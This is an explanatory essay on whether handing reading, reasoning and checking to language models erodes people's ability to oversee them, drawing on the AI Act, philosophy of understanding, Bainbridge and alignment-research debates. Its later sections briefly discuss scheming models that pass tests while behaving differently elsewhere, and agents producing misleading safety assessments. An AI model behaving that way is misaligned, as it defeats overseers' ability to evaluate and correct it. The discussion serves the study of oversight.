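# Whether delegating understanding to language models undermines human oversight of them

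## Delegating work to language models and overseeing them

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next from the text so far. Engineers build one by adjusting billions of numerical settings until the program predicts well across a very large body of writing and code. Nobody writes down the rules it ends up following. Most people first met these models as chatbots, which answer one message at a time. An agent is a language model that carries out many steps with tools, such as editing files or running experiments, without a person directing each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) counts the surrounding software as part of the agent too, because the model needs that software to act on anything. A chatbot gives its user one output to judge at a time, while an agent generates intermediate actions and results faster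 than a person can meaningfully review them, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026).

Human judgement shapes a model before anyone uses it. During training, people commonly rate the model's answers, and engineers adjust the model to favour the kinds of answers the raters preferred. Testers then look for faults and dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists test results, outside research, consultation with experts and monitoring after release among the sources for the company's risk assessments. Someone at the company then decides whether to release the model. After release, the judgement is mostly left to users, who write the instructions and review the results. Users of agents also answer permission prompts, which pause the agent until the user approves or refuses an action such as deleting a file. Developers can train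 models on these interactions, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop in which poor oversight by users reinforces itself through training.

### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means giving a model a task and some discretion over how to do it. Engineers ranked degrees of delegation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea equipment.

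Feng and colleagues use five levels and name each after the part left to the user. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over any piece of it. A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or wants a signature for something consequential. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all. (An older scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, names the machine's part instead, so a "consultant" there is an AI that a person calls in.)

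An agent's level of autonomy is a design choice. Feng and colleagues sketch how one agent, with the same model and tools, would work at each of the five levels when a user asks for help understanding what generative AI has done to the American economy. A very capable agent can still stop to consult its user before every action, while a weak one with only a calculator can run all day in the background with nobody watching.

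They also propose a way to measure the level. An evaluator lets the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then adds human help round by round until the agent reaches a pass mark. This measures the least help the agent needs, but not what the helper needs to know. Mitchell and colleagues object to such scales for this reason, arguing that the scales describe how the user's role shifts but miss the mental demands that each shift brings.

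To illustrate those demands, suppose a hospital changes how it discharges patients and wants to know whether fewer of them return within thirty days. An analyst has records for the three months before the change and the three months after it, with 400 discharges in each month. Recorded returns fell from 180 of 1,200 patients (15 percent) to 150 of 1,200 (12.5 percent), so the new procedure seems to work. But the hospital exported the file on the last day of the sixth month, when most of the patients discharged that month had not yet had thirty days in which to return. If the procedure changed nothing and returns were spread evenly over the thirty days, the file would still show a drop to about 150, with 60 returns from each of the first two months after the change and about 30 from the third.

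**The analyst does the work.** The analyst has to know what the hospital is asking, how the records were produced and enough statistics to compare two rates. This is the most demanding arrangement, but it also gives the analyst a fair chance of noticing the problem without looking for it, because anyone who writes the code that counts returns within thirty days has a reason to ask whether thirty days have passed.

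**A model drafts and the analyst checks.** The analyst hands over the file and gets back code, a chart and a paragraph of findings. Function names and syntax no longer matter much. But every line of the draft may be correct and the analysis still wrong, because it lacks a line excluding patients discharged too recently to count. To notice the omission, the analyst needs an independent idea of what the analysis should contain, as well as the export date, which may not be in the file.

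**A model does the work and the analyst approves.** At this level, an agent cleans the data, picks the method, runs it and writes the report. It stops twice, to ask for a password and for permission to send the report to the hospital's managers. The analyst has to know which actions could do harm and what to ask about a result that looks finished. In Feng and colleagues' example, the agent chooses the datasets itself, then asks the user to confirm that the report should be a casual document with bullet points. The user has no say over the data unless they ask for it. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as one of the unsolved problems at this level.

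**A model does the work and another model checks it.** This arrangement fits the same scale, since Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another AI. The analyst reads a verdict on the analysis, perhaps without opening the analysis. The analyst now mainly has to know what instructions the checking model had, how often it misses errors of this sort, and whether the two models tend to make the same mistakes. If nobody gave the checking model the export date, it has little chance of finding the fault. The analyst also still has to know what the hospital will do with the answer, because that determines which errors matter.

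More human involvement does not always improve the result. Feng and colleagues defend the observer level for some cases, arguing that when the material is too complex for users to understand, their interventions may introduce errors that the agent alone would have avoided.

### What oversight asks of a person

Human oversight means that a person monitors, questions, corrects or stops what an AI system does. Dealing with a wrong result, such as the one in the hospital example, takes four abilities: noticing, interpreting, intervening and overriding. The analyst has to notice that the whole fall in returns occurs in the final month, and interpret it as an effect of the export date, although the report attributes it to the procedure. The analyst intervenes by halting the agent before the report goes out, and overrides the finding by setting it aside and telling the managers that these records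 show no improvement. Oversight also includes a fifth ability, steering, which means setting and changing what a model works towards, and which matters even when nothing has gone wrong. In this example, steering might mean deciding that the hospital should look at deaths after discharge as well as returns.

The European Union has written much the same list into law. Its AI Act, whose current wording is reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. For systems that identify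 people remotely from their bodily features, the law generally bars action on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. This is a modest demand, since a person can know about the tendency and still give in to it. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds the awareness duty hard to enforce, and criticizes the Act for concentrating on providers when a system's design and the setting in which it is used also cause the bias. Mitchell and colleagues criticize governance frameworks more broadly, including the AI Act, for specifying what overseers must be able to do with little attention to whether a person can realistically do it at each decision.

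None of these duties applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026, postponed them. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and biometric identification, they apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. The hospital's analysis would probably fall outside the high-risk category, as would much everyday delegation to agents. Article 14 is still useful in those cases as a careful description of what oversight consists of.

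### Where the present wording comes from

On 4 February 2026 kache, a user of the social network X, posted "you can outsource your thinking but you cannot outsource your understanding". Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and worked on Tesla's driver-assistance system, made the line widely known. He quoted it on stage at an investor's conference in San Francisco on 20 April (Sequoia, *AI Ascent 2026*, 2026). Ten days later Karpathy (2026) reposted kache's post, saying he had been citing the quote a lot. The repost had about 794,000 views by the next day.

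Karpathy spoke as someone who delegates heavily. Ma (2026) had reported on his change of habits a month earlier, in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*. On stage, Karpathy said that since December he could not remember the last time he had corrected an agent's code. In May he joined the AI company Anthropic to work on training its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

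Karpathy explained the line by saying that he needs to understand the work to direct it. He is still part of the system, he said, and information still has to get into his brain. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, which quotes the interview verbatim, quotes him as saying he is "becoming a bottleneck" in knowing what to build, why it is worth doing and how to direct his agents. The edited transcript in his *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026) adds that "you cannot be a good director if you do not understand". Karpathy delegated the cleanup of that transcript and the writing of the summary to a model, then read the result and found no glaring mistakes.

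As an example of what a director has to understand, he described an app he had built that turns a photograph of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. Customers signed in with a Google account and paid through a separate service, and his agent matched payments to accounts by email address. The code was plausible, but a customer who used two addresses could pay and receive nothing. Catching the mistake required understanding how people and accounts relate, but no rare programming skill. He has been glad to forget other things, such as what various programming libraries call their options for rearranging tables of numbers, though he says he still needs to know when an operation copies data in memory and when it only gives a new view of the same data.

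The line contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that present models, in Karpathy's view, "do not fully excel at understanding", though he sees nothing fundamental to stop their taste and judgement from improving. The second is that a person has to know what the work is for, however good the models get. The line's division between thinking and understanding is also open to dispute. Skycak replies in *You Can Only Outsource The Thinking You’ve Already Thought* that understanding is the product of thinking, so people can safely hand over only thinking they have already done themselves.

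The question is whether people who delegate the reading, reasoning and checking in their work to language models can still oversee those models. One view is that they cannot for long, because oversight requires skills that people maintain by doing the work themselves. The World Economic Forum's online essay *The oversight paradox* makes roughly this argument. The other view is that they can, either because people may still understand work that a tool does for them or because they can establish that an output is correct without understanding it.

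## What it is to understand an output, a system or a task

Understanding something means grasping why it is the case well enough to explain it, apply it to new cases and notice when it fails. The philosopher Alison Hills similarly defines understanding why something is so as a set of abilities, which are to follow someone else's explanation of it, give one unaided, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. Believing the explanation is not enough. In Hills's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), someone accepts on another person's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but has only a dim sense of how the two claims are related.

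In the hospital example, recorded returns fell because the file was exported too early. An analyst who understands this can explain why an early export lowers the count, and can work out that a file exported a month later should show no fall if the new procedure made no difference. If the later file does show a fall, the analyst has reason to look for another cause, whereas someone with no expectation would have no reason to be surprised.

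Philosophers disagree about what a person grasps when they understand something. Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, argues that people grasp causal relationships themselves, not just statements about them. On this view, understanding is like having a map of what depends on what, which a person can use to see how a change in one place would affect the rest. Zagzebski, in *Recovering Understanding*, considers a broader range of objects, including cars, pieces of music and a person's character, and holds that people represent these through pictures or diagrams more than through sentences. Elgin (2023), in *An Anatomy of Understanding*, considers whole subjects, points out that science makes sense of them with models and idealizations that distort the facts, and concludes that understanding a subject cannot consist only of true beliefs.

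If Elgin is right, a one-page diagram of a large program may be all an overseer needs to see where the program will go wrong, even though it leaves out nearly everything in the program. Grimm's view suggests testing such a diagram by changing something and checking whether the diagram still gives the right answer. Zagzebski thinks a person who understands something must be able to put the reasons into words, while Grimm allows for understanding that a person cannot articulate. Either way, being able to state reasons is useful in oversight, since a person who halts an agent usually has to justify the decision.

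### Knowledge, skill and the feeling of understanding

Knowledge can come in isolated pieces. A person can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, without any idea why or when it will stop. In the same way, the hospital's managers can know from a reliable analyst that the fall in returns is spurious.

Understanding without knowledge may also be possible. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines someone whose house has burned down and who, among many plausible but mistaken accounts of the fire, happens to consult the one source that correctly blames faulty wiring. Pritchard and Hills hold that this person understands why the house burned down but does not know why, because they could so easily have asked someone else. Other philosophers, including Grimm, think understanding and knowledge have the same requirements here. If Pritchard and Hills are right, someone who happens to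 consult the one reliable model among several misleading ones may understand the matter and still need to verify the explanation. A correct explanation that an unreliable model gives by chance would not give them understanding, because Pritchard requires the source itself to be reliable.

Understanding a task is also different from being able to do it by hand. Philosophers largely agree that understanding involves constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions. Sullivan argues in *Understanding* that these are cognitive abilities of the kind found in ordinary knowledge, not practical know-how. A hospital manager can see why an analysis should leave out patients discharged last week without being able to write the code that excludes them. Conversely, a clerk can calculate a percentage correctly by following a recipe without knowing what the percentage is for. Many people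 may still come to understand a task by doing it. In *The comprehension cursor*, deimos28 recalls the computer scientist Peter Naur's view that programmers form a theory of the matter at hand by programming.

The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Carl Hempel had warned earlier that a bad explanation can remove puzzlement just as a good one can, and conspiracy theories do this very well. According to deimos28, a programmer writing code by hand gets stuck when their picture of the program is wrong, and the resulting unease prompts them to correct it, but someone who lets an agent write the code may never get stuck. The unease also depends on comprehension, so a programmer whose comprehension is fading may get less warning of it.

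### Whether an explanation can pass understanding on

Philosophers call learning from what other people say "testimony". Testimony passes on knowledge easily. If a friend says that the next train leaves at 4:15, the listener normally knows it too. Many philosophers think that understanding is not passed on this way. Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, argued that a pupil can learn from a teacher that certain statements prove a theorem, but has to see for themselves how the statements fit together. Hills argues that if understanding is an ability, it should be as hard to pass on as other abilities, such as swimming, which hardly anyone learns from a textbook.

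*Testifying Understanding* (Boyd 2017) quotes a second version of Pritchard's example of the burned house. The owner's young son asks why the house burned down, and his father tells him that the wiring was faulty. The boy now knows the cause, but he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so he does not understand why the house burned down.

In *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, Grimm (2019) replies that philosophers have relied too much on hard examples. At Paddington Station in London, he heard an announcement that a passenger's illness had delayed the train to King's Cross and that a bus was waiting upstairs. Everyone on the platform understood why the train was late, without a lesson or a moment of illumination, because they already knew how trains run and how an illness can delay one. Grimm concludes that understanding passes easily to a hearer who is "primed" and hardly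 at all to one who is not. He thinks the same holds for knowledge, since nobody can learn a fact from a sentence in a language they cannot read.

Boyd also distinguishes what is easy for anyone to understand from what is easy for a particular person, given their background. A baseball fan can understand from one remark why a pitcher deliberately let a strong batter walk to first base, while someone who has never seen the game would need much more explanation.

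Grimm accepts that the passengers at Paddington understood very little, but compares this to passing on a mild case of flu, which is still flu. This counters the claim that understanding can never be passed on. It is less reassuring for oversight, where the amount of understanding matters. The passengers could rule out a strike or broken equipment, but they could not have judged whether the railway had handled the delay well.

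The same reasoning applies when a model gives the explanation. Suppose the agent in the hospital example had added that the fall might not be real because the last month's patients had "incomplete follow-up". An analyst would see the problem at once, but a manager who had never seen the phrase could repeat the warning without being able to use it. However, the manager could ask the model what the phrase means and keep asking until the point was clear, which most written reports don't allow.

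Malfatti (2025), in *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, tested how well ChatGPT can help someone understand something. Malfatti assumes that understanding depends on how well all of a person's beliefs fit together, so a good teacher has to see which belief is causing the trouble. In Malfatti's example, a pupil sees flamingos at Lake Constance and guesses that they escaped from a zoo. The teacher realizes that the pupil thinks the lake is too cold for wild flamingos, and connects the birds to the mild November weather and to parrots the class saw the week before. Malfatti then told ChatGPT about the flamingos and remarked that it was weird, without asking for a cause. ChatGPT suggested that the birds might have migrated off course, escaped or been deliberately released. When asked, it also adapted its explanation for a four-year-old.

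Malfatti judges that an average reader would probably gain some understanding from the answer. That is plausible, but Malfatti tested no readers, and the list left out the milder winters that the teacher had used to explain the birds. Malfatti also notes that the model tailored its replies to types of people rather than individuals. Herman and Lara-Steidel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence on Campus*, conclude that AI can help students develop understanding but cannot provide it without their effort. Grimm would largely agree, since he thinks every hearer has some work to do, though it is sometimes too quick to notice.

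### The task, the output and the model

An overseer might understand the task, the output, or the inner workings of the model that produced it. Understanding the task means knowing what the hospital wants to find out, what it will do with the answer and which mistakes would be serious. Understanding the output means seeing why this analysis reaches its conclusion and what would change it. Understanding the inner workings would mean being able to explain how billions of numerical settings turned the request and the file into this analysis.

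Nobody understands much about the inner workings of large language models. Engineers can read every number in a model they have built, and researchers have worked out what some of its parts do. But they cannot generally use those numbers to explain why a large model chose one statistical method over another, or to predict what it would choose in a similar case. Asking the model only produces another output, which may justify the choice very well without describing how the model made it.

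People can still learn how a model behaves without understanding its mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* distinguishes a functional understanding of how to operate a device from a mechanistic understanding of how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Similarly, an analyst can learn that a model handles missing dates badly and does better when given a description of how the hospital collected the data. The EU's AI Act requires overseers to understand a system's relevant capacities and limitations, and functional understanding would meet much of that requirement.

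Most of the argument about delegation concerns the task and the output, because delegation can only take away understanding that people would otherwise have had. An analyst who does the hospital's work by hand learns about discharges, dates and returns, but nothing about how a language model works internally. If oversight required fully understanding a model's inner workings, nobody would have overseen a large language model, and delegating less would not help. The inner workings matter more if a model might conceal what it is doing, because its outputs would then be poor evidence of what it is doing.

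Understanding the task may also require more than the abilities Hills lists. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's account, applied to moral questions, cannot explain why first-hand experience is important. Whether a hospital should accept more returns in exchange for shorter stays is partly a moral question. Someone who has cared for a relative sent home too early may understand something about it that a correct explanation would not give them.

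### Whether thinking and understanding can come apart

The slogan Karpathy popularized assumes that a person can hand over thinking and keep understanding. Skycak replies that understanding is the product of thinking. If so, a person who hands over the thinking also gives up the understanding. Skycak accepts automating a line of thought that people repeat in exactly the same mechanical way, but he thinks automation most often fails because people rush into it without knowing what they are automating.

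*Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, a 2026 commentary, agrees that understanding requires thinking. But it says that some uses of language models may leave understanding intact, and that people can avoid some illusions by actively deciding which parts of their thinking to replace.

Skycak is right that nobody comes to understand something without thinking about it, but understanding a piece of work takes different thinking from producing it. The passengers at Paddington did not investigate the delay, and most people who understand a proof did not discover it. A reader of a proof has to follow the steps and see why each is needed, which usually takes far less thinking than finding the proof did. People can also do this thinking after the work exists. Skycak's rule that people can outsource only what they have "already thought" is therefore sensible advice for automating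 a routine, but too strict as a general account of understanding.

A more accurate slogan would be that people can delegate producing a result but have to do the work of understanding it themselves. They can also go without that understanding and rely on someone else's, as everyone does with experts. Skycak's warning still applies in practice, because someone who writes an analysis has to do much of the thinking that understanding requires, whereas someone who receives a finished one can skip it.

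### Illusions of understanding

People often fail to notice that they have skipped it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments from 2002 in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this with everyday objects. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how the item works, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They also rated their understanding again.

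Across variations of this procedure, participants rated their understanding higher before writing the explanations than after. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated themselves more about mechanisms than about facts such as capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, or the plots of films, which suggests that the hard writing task had not simply made them more modest. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again in three studies with 607 participants in all. They also examined whether power makes it worse, and found that power raised general overconfidence but had only a small effect on this illusion.

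None of these participants was using a language model, but there are reasons to expect the same illusion in people who do. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reports that learners seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains things to them, partly because they assume that if they understand what happens, they also understand the mechanism behind it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they "know" whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that such illusions will increase as outside information becomes easier to reach. Rozenblit and Keil's participants discovered their ignorance by having to write an explanation, and people who have a model write it for them may not make that discovery.

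Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett applied the idea to research in a 2024 article in *Nature*, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They described four roles that scientists hope AI will fill. An "oracle" would read and summarize the literature, and a "surrogate" would generate data, for example by standing in for human participants. A "quant" would analyse data too large or complex for people, and an "arbiter" would judge the merit of papers. Messeri and Crockett argued that scientists who trust AI in these roles may overestimate how deeply they understand what they study. Such scientists may also believe that they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools, or believe that the tools have no standpoint.

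The last two illusions affect whole fields as well as individuals. If most laboratories adopt the same tools, some questions and methods may crowd out the rest, and fewer people will be able to notice. Messeri and Crockett feared a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less". They argued from earlier research and did not measure whether scientists who use AI understand less than those who do not.

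### Three cases

A hospital manager who cannot program receives the agent's report on returns. The manager knows why the hospital wants the figure and asks whether every patient in the file had thirty days to return. By Hills's standard, this manager may understand the task very well and the output well enough to reject it. But the manager could not find out that the program had counted some patients twice unless the totals looked odd. So a person can oversee some aspects of the work but not others, and whether the manager understands it depends on which aspect is meant.

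A patient takes a drug that slows blood clotting, one tablet each morning, because a doctor prescribed it. At first the patient knows only what to do. Then the doctor explains what the drug does, and the patient works out that having a tooth removed could cause heavier bleeding and warns the dentist. The doctor has passed on useful understanding in one sentence, as Grimm would expect, because the patient already knew what clotting is for. The patient still cannot judge the dose and has to trust the doctor about it. But the patient may understand the aims of the treatment, such as which risks are worth taking, better than the doctor does.

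An engineer maintains the hospital's analysis and can recite the model's explanation that patients discharged shortly before the export have not had time to return. The managers then decide to count returns within sixty days instead of thirty, and ask how this will affect the false fall. Suppose again that the new procedure changed nothing and that returns are spread evenly over the period. By the export date, patients from the first month after the change have all had the full sixty days. Patients from the second month have had about 45 days on average, so the file contains three-quarters of their returns. Patients from the last month have had about 15 days, so the file contains a quarter of theirs. In total, it contains two months' worth of returns instead of three, and the false fall doubles from a sixth to a third.

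An engineer who cannot even tell that the false fall would grow does not understand the explanation, even if they can recite it fluently. They may not realize this until someone asks. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) recommends preregistration, in which scientists commit to their predictions before they see the results, to expose such illusions. The engineer could do the same by predicting the result of the sixty-day count in writing before running it, without asking the model.

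## The argument that steering a model requires understanding

People who think that delegation undermines oversight usually rely on an argument with three premises:

1. A person can correct or redirect a model only if they understand enough to tell good work from bad.
2. Handing the thinking to the model lowers that understanding over time.
3. Nothing else can fully stand in for the understanding they lose.

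Sustained delegation undermines oversight if three claims are true: steering a model requires understanding the work, delegation erodes that understanding, and nothing else can replace it. If people could steer without understanding, forgetting how the work is done would not weaken their oversight. If their understanding survived delegation, they would have nothing to replace. And if they lost it, oversight might still work as long as something else, such as a program that checks every result, could do the same job. This section examines the first claim, and later sections examine the other two, which matter to oversight only if the first is true.

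### The operator of an automatic plant

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made most of this argument about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge observed that designers automate a plant because they think its human operator is unreliable, but leave the operator whatever tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced.

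Taking over requires practice that the operator no longer gets. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only been watching may handle the controls like a beginner. They then struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Despite being out of practice, operators need more skill than normal when they take over, because something has usually gone wrong by then.

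Operators' knowledge fades too. They learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, and Bainbridge doubted that they would understand or remember much from classroom teaching without practice. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to find this out, but someone answering an alarm has no time to do so.

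Monitoring is harder than it sounds, because after about half an hour even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

The plant uses a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does. The operator cannot check those decisions as fast as the computer makes them, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator can know which ones to accept, even with better alarms. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her argument is an early version of the premise that people cannot correct work they do not understand, and her points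 about practice and knowledge support the premise that delegation lowers understanding.

Bainbridge also reported a concern that the damage would come late, because former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of the time and later generations would not have their skills. She suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most investment in operator training.

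Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on earlier research, some of which is less pessimistic than the paper. In one study, pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think. Accidents provide some support for Bainbridge's worry. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article that applies her points to generative AI, cites China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that fell 30,000 feet in 1985. The crew's reliance on the autopilot during an engine failure contributed to the pilot's disorientation.

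Some of these problems are milder with language models than with automated plants. A person reviewing a report can usually stop the agent and spend an afternoon on the report, whereas a plant operator may have only minutes or seconds to act. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. Reading an analysis also does not require the finely timed movements that operators get worse at without practice. And a person who has lost track of the work can ask the model to explain it. Control panels in 1983 did not offer this.

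Other differences make oversight harder. In a plant, an alarm can sound when a reading such as temperature or pressure leaves its permitted range, but an analysis of hospital returns has no such alarm. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but a language model's wrong answers often read as smoothly as its right ones. She also advised that where operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods they can follow, even if other methods are more efficient. Engineers could follow this advice when they wrote the computer's rules, but nobody wrote the rules a language model follows. Automation often left diagnosis to the plant operator, but people now delegate that to models too.

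### The client who wanted seven perpendicular lines

Some researchers hope to use AI for alignment research, which is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. John Wentworth, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), argues that the people delegating the work would be the main obstacle. He compares them to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

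Wentworth makes three claims about clients like this. They do not know what to ask for, or even whether a request makes sense. They cannot tell good experts from bad ones. And they often do not notice when the work has failed, so they cannot improve it by trial and error.

Wentworth supports the claim about recognizing experts by quoting the programmer and essayist Paul Graham. Graham argues that a company cannot make its products beautiful just by hiring a great designer, because people without taste will not recognize one. They cannot judge a designer's portfolio, and awards and previous jobs depend more on fashion and connections than on ability. Wentworth thinks people who train an AI have the same problem. If they lack expertise, they cannot reliably reward expert answers, because they cannot tell expert answers from ones that only sound expert.

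In Wentworth's main example, someone asks an early GPT model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model only continues the text in a likely way. A colleague uses tools to examine the model's inner workings and correctly reports that it is not trying to deceive anyone. Their boss then trusts the answer, mistaking evidence that the model is not lying for evidence that it is right. The example is dated, because developers now train models to answer questions, but Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler anyway. He advises people who hope to delegate alignment research to learn more about alignment themselves, and thinks that even partial understanding would help.

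A commenter who later reviewed Wentworth's post objects that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so clients can benefit from work they could not have done. If that were false, the commenter adds, even someone who solved alignment would fail to convince most of the people who mattered. But the commenter can easily imagine a reckless AI company asking its own AI about alignment and then following the reckless plans it suggests.

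Other readers pointed out that non-experts often work productively with experts, and that a good chief executive need not be able to do the company's specialized engineering. They are right, but chief executives usually have other ways to judge the work. They can see whether the product sells, ask a second expert, and look at the first expert's past work. Graham chose a field where such evidence is unusually weak, because it takes taste to see whether a design is beautiful. By contrast, someone who orders a bridge can see that it has collapsed without knowing any engineering, although they would need some to recognize the danger beforehand.

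Some readers also objected that, by Wentworth's argument, people too ignorant to recognize a solution could not find one without AI either. However, people who work on a problem themselves learn about it, which makes them better at judging solutions, including an AI's. This is a reason to follow Wentworth's advice rather than give up on delegation altogether.

### Judging the work and judging the worker

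The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more optimistic than Wentworth, partly because he thinks people can evaluate work by examining either the output or the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a textbook on string theory is accurate can try to follow the physics, or can check the reputations of the professors who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. Most real judgements combine the two. A manager's code review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs an employee has deliberately hidden. If the manager also has good reason to think the employee is honest, the review may be enough.

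Evaluating the process gives people some control over work they cannot follow. Suppose researchers can check a model's answers to easy and medium physics problems but not to hard ones. They can train the model on the easy problems and test it on the medium ones. If it does well, they have some evidence about how it will do on the hard ones. The method fails if the model is scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims), because it could then behave well on the tests and differently elsewhere.

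Carlsmith also argues that some fields rely more on human judgement than others. In some work, people only need to check whether a number has improved, such as a model's score at predicting text. In ordinary science and mathematics, they can use experiments and proofs. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and predictions about the distant future, they can only think and argue, and people have a poor record of settling such questions.

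Much alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating that part. He proposes automating it first, then using the automated researchers to improve how people evaluate conceptual work. They might, for example, test whether physicists who do not know string theory can use AI to reproduce recent results that the AI has never seen. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is less hopeful, noting that revenue will eventually show whether capabilities research has succeeded, whereas only fallible human judgement can evaluate alignment.

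Carlsmith weakens the premise that steering requires understanding, but does not refute it, because evaluating a process takes understanding too. Suppose the hospital's managers know no statistics and test their agent on ten old analyses whose correct answers they know. The agent gets all ten right, but the hospital exported those files months after the last patient went home, so none had the fault that the early export caused in the new file. The results are therefore evidence only about how the agent handles complete files. To notice this limit, the managers would have to think about when the hospital exported each file, and a manager who did that might have caught the fault directly.

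*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar worry about alignment research. It argues that even agents that are not scheming could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, because much of the work consists of fuzzy tasks that people are poor at judging. A company might then release a dangerous system believing it was safe.

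Carlsmith also questions whether the understanding has to be human. He agrees that building a superintelligence safely would probably require understanding it deeply, but points out that AI systems might be doing the building by then, and could be the ones who understand it. He worries "a bit" that delegation might weaken human understanding and control even if the AI systems behave broadly as people intend, but he thinks the safety benefits would probably be worth it. He may be right, but that doesn't show that people could still steer. If only the AI systems understood the work, people would have to rely on evidence about the systems, like the hospital managers with their ten old files.

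The premise is easier to defend if it requires people to understand either the work or the evidence that whoever did it is reliable. They would also need to understand the purpose of the task, because neither the work nor that evidence shows whether anyone should have wanted the result. This version requires less than understanding everything, but it doesn't specify how much understanding is enough.

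### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the least understanding a person in a particular role must keep for their oversight to be more than a formality. A person above the threshold can find errors that fluent writing conceals, rebuild the reasoning behind a result when the system fails, and recognize when a task should stop or go to someone else. They hold that strength in one of these abilities cannot make up for weakness in another. A doctor who could explain a diagnosis perfectly but never recognized a case as too uncertain to decide would be below the threshold.

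Their position rests on four claims:

- Understanding deteriorates when working conditions discourage active reasoning.
- Oversight often collapses at a threshold instead of declining steadily.
- Having a human in the loop is not enough unless that person can recover their understanding when they need it.
- Whether they can recover it depends on the design of the software and support from the institution, and not just on how much the system reveals about its reasoning.

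Lin and colleagues distinguish falling below the threshold from three problems that automation researchers already study. Automation bias concerns how people behave when they make a decision. Someone may question a model's suggestions today while losing the ability to do so, and someone who accepts them lazily may still be able to work out the answer. Complacency means paying less attention because a system usually works, but even an attentive person may notice at once that something is wrong and not know what to do about it. Deskilling usually means losing the ability to do a task by hand, and people can lose some of that ability without falling below the threshold. A programmer may forget a language's syntax, but must still know what a program should always do, how it could fail and why its designers built it that way.

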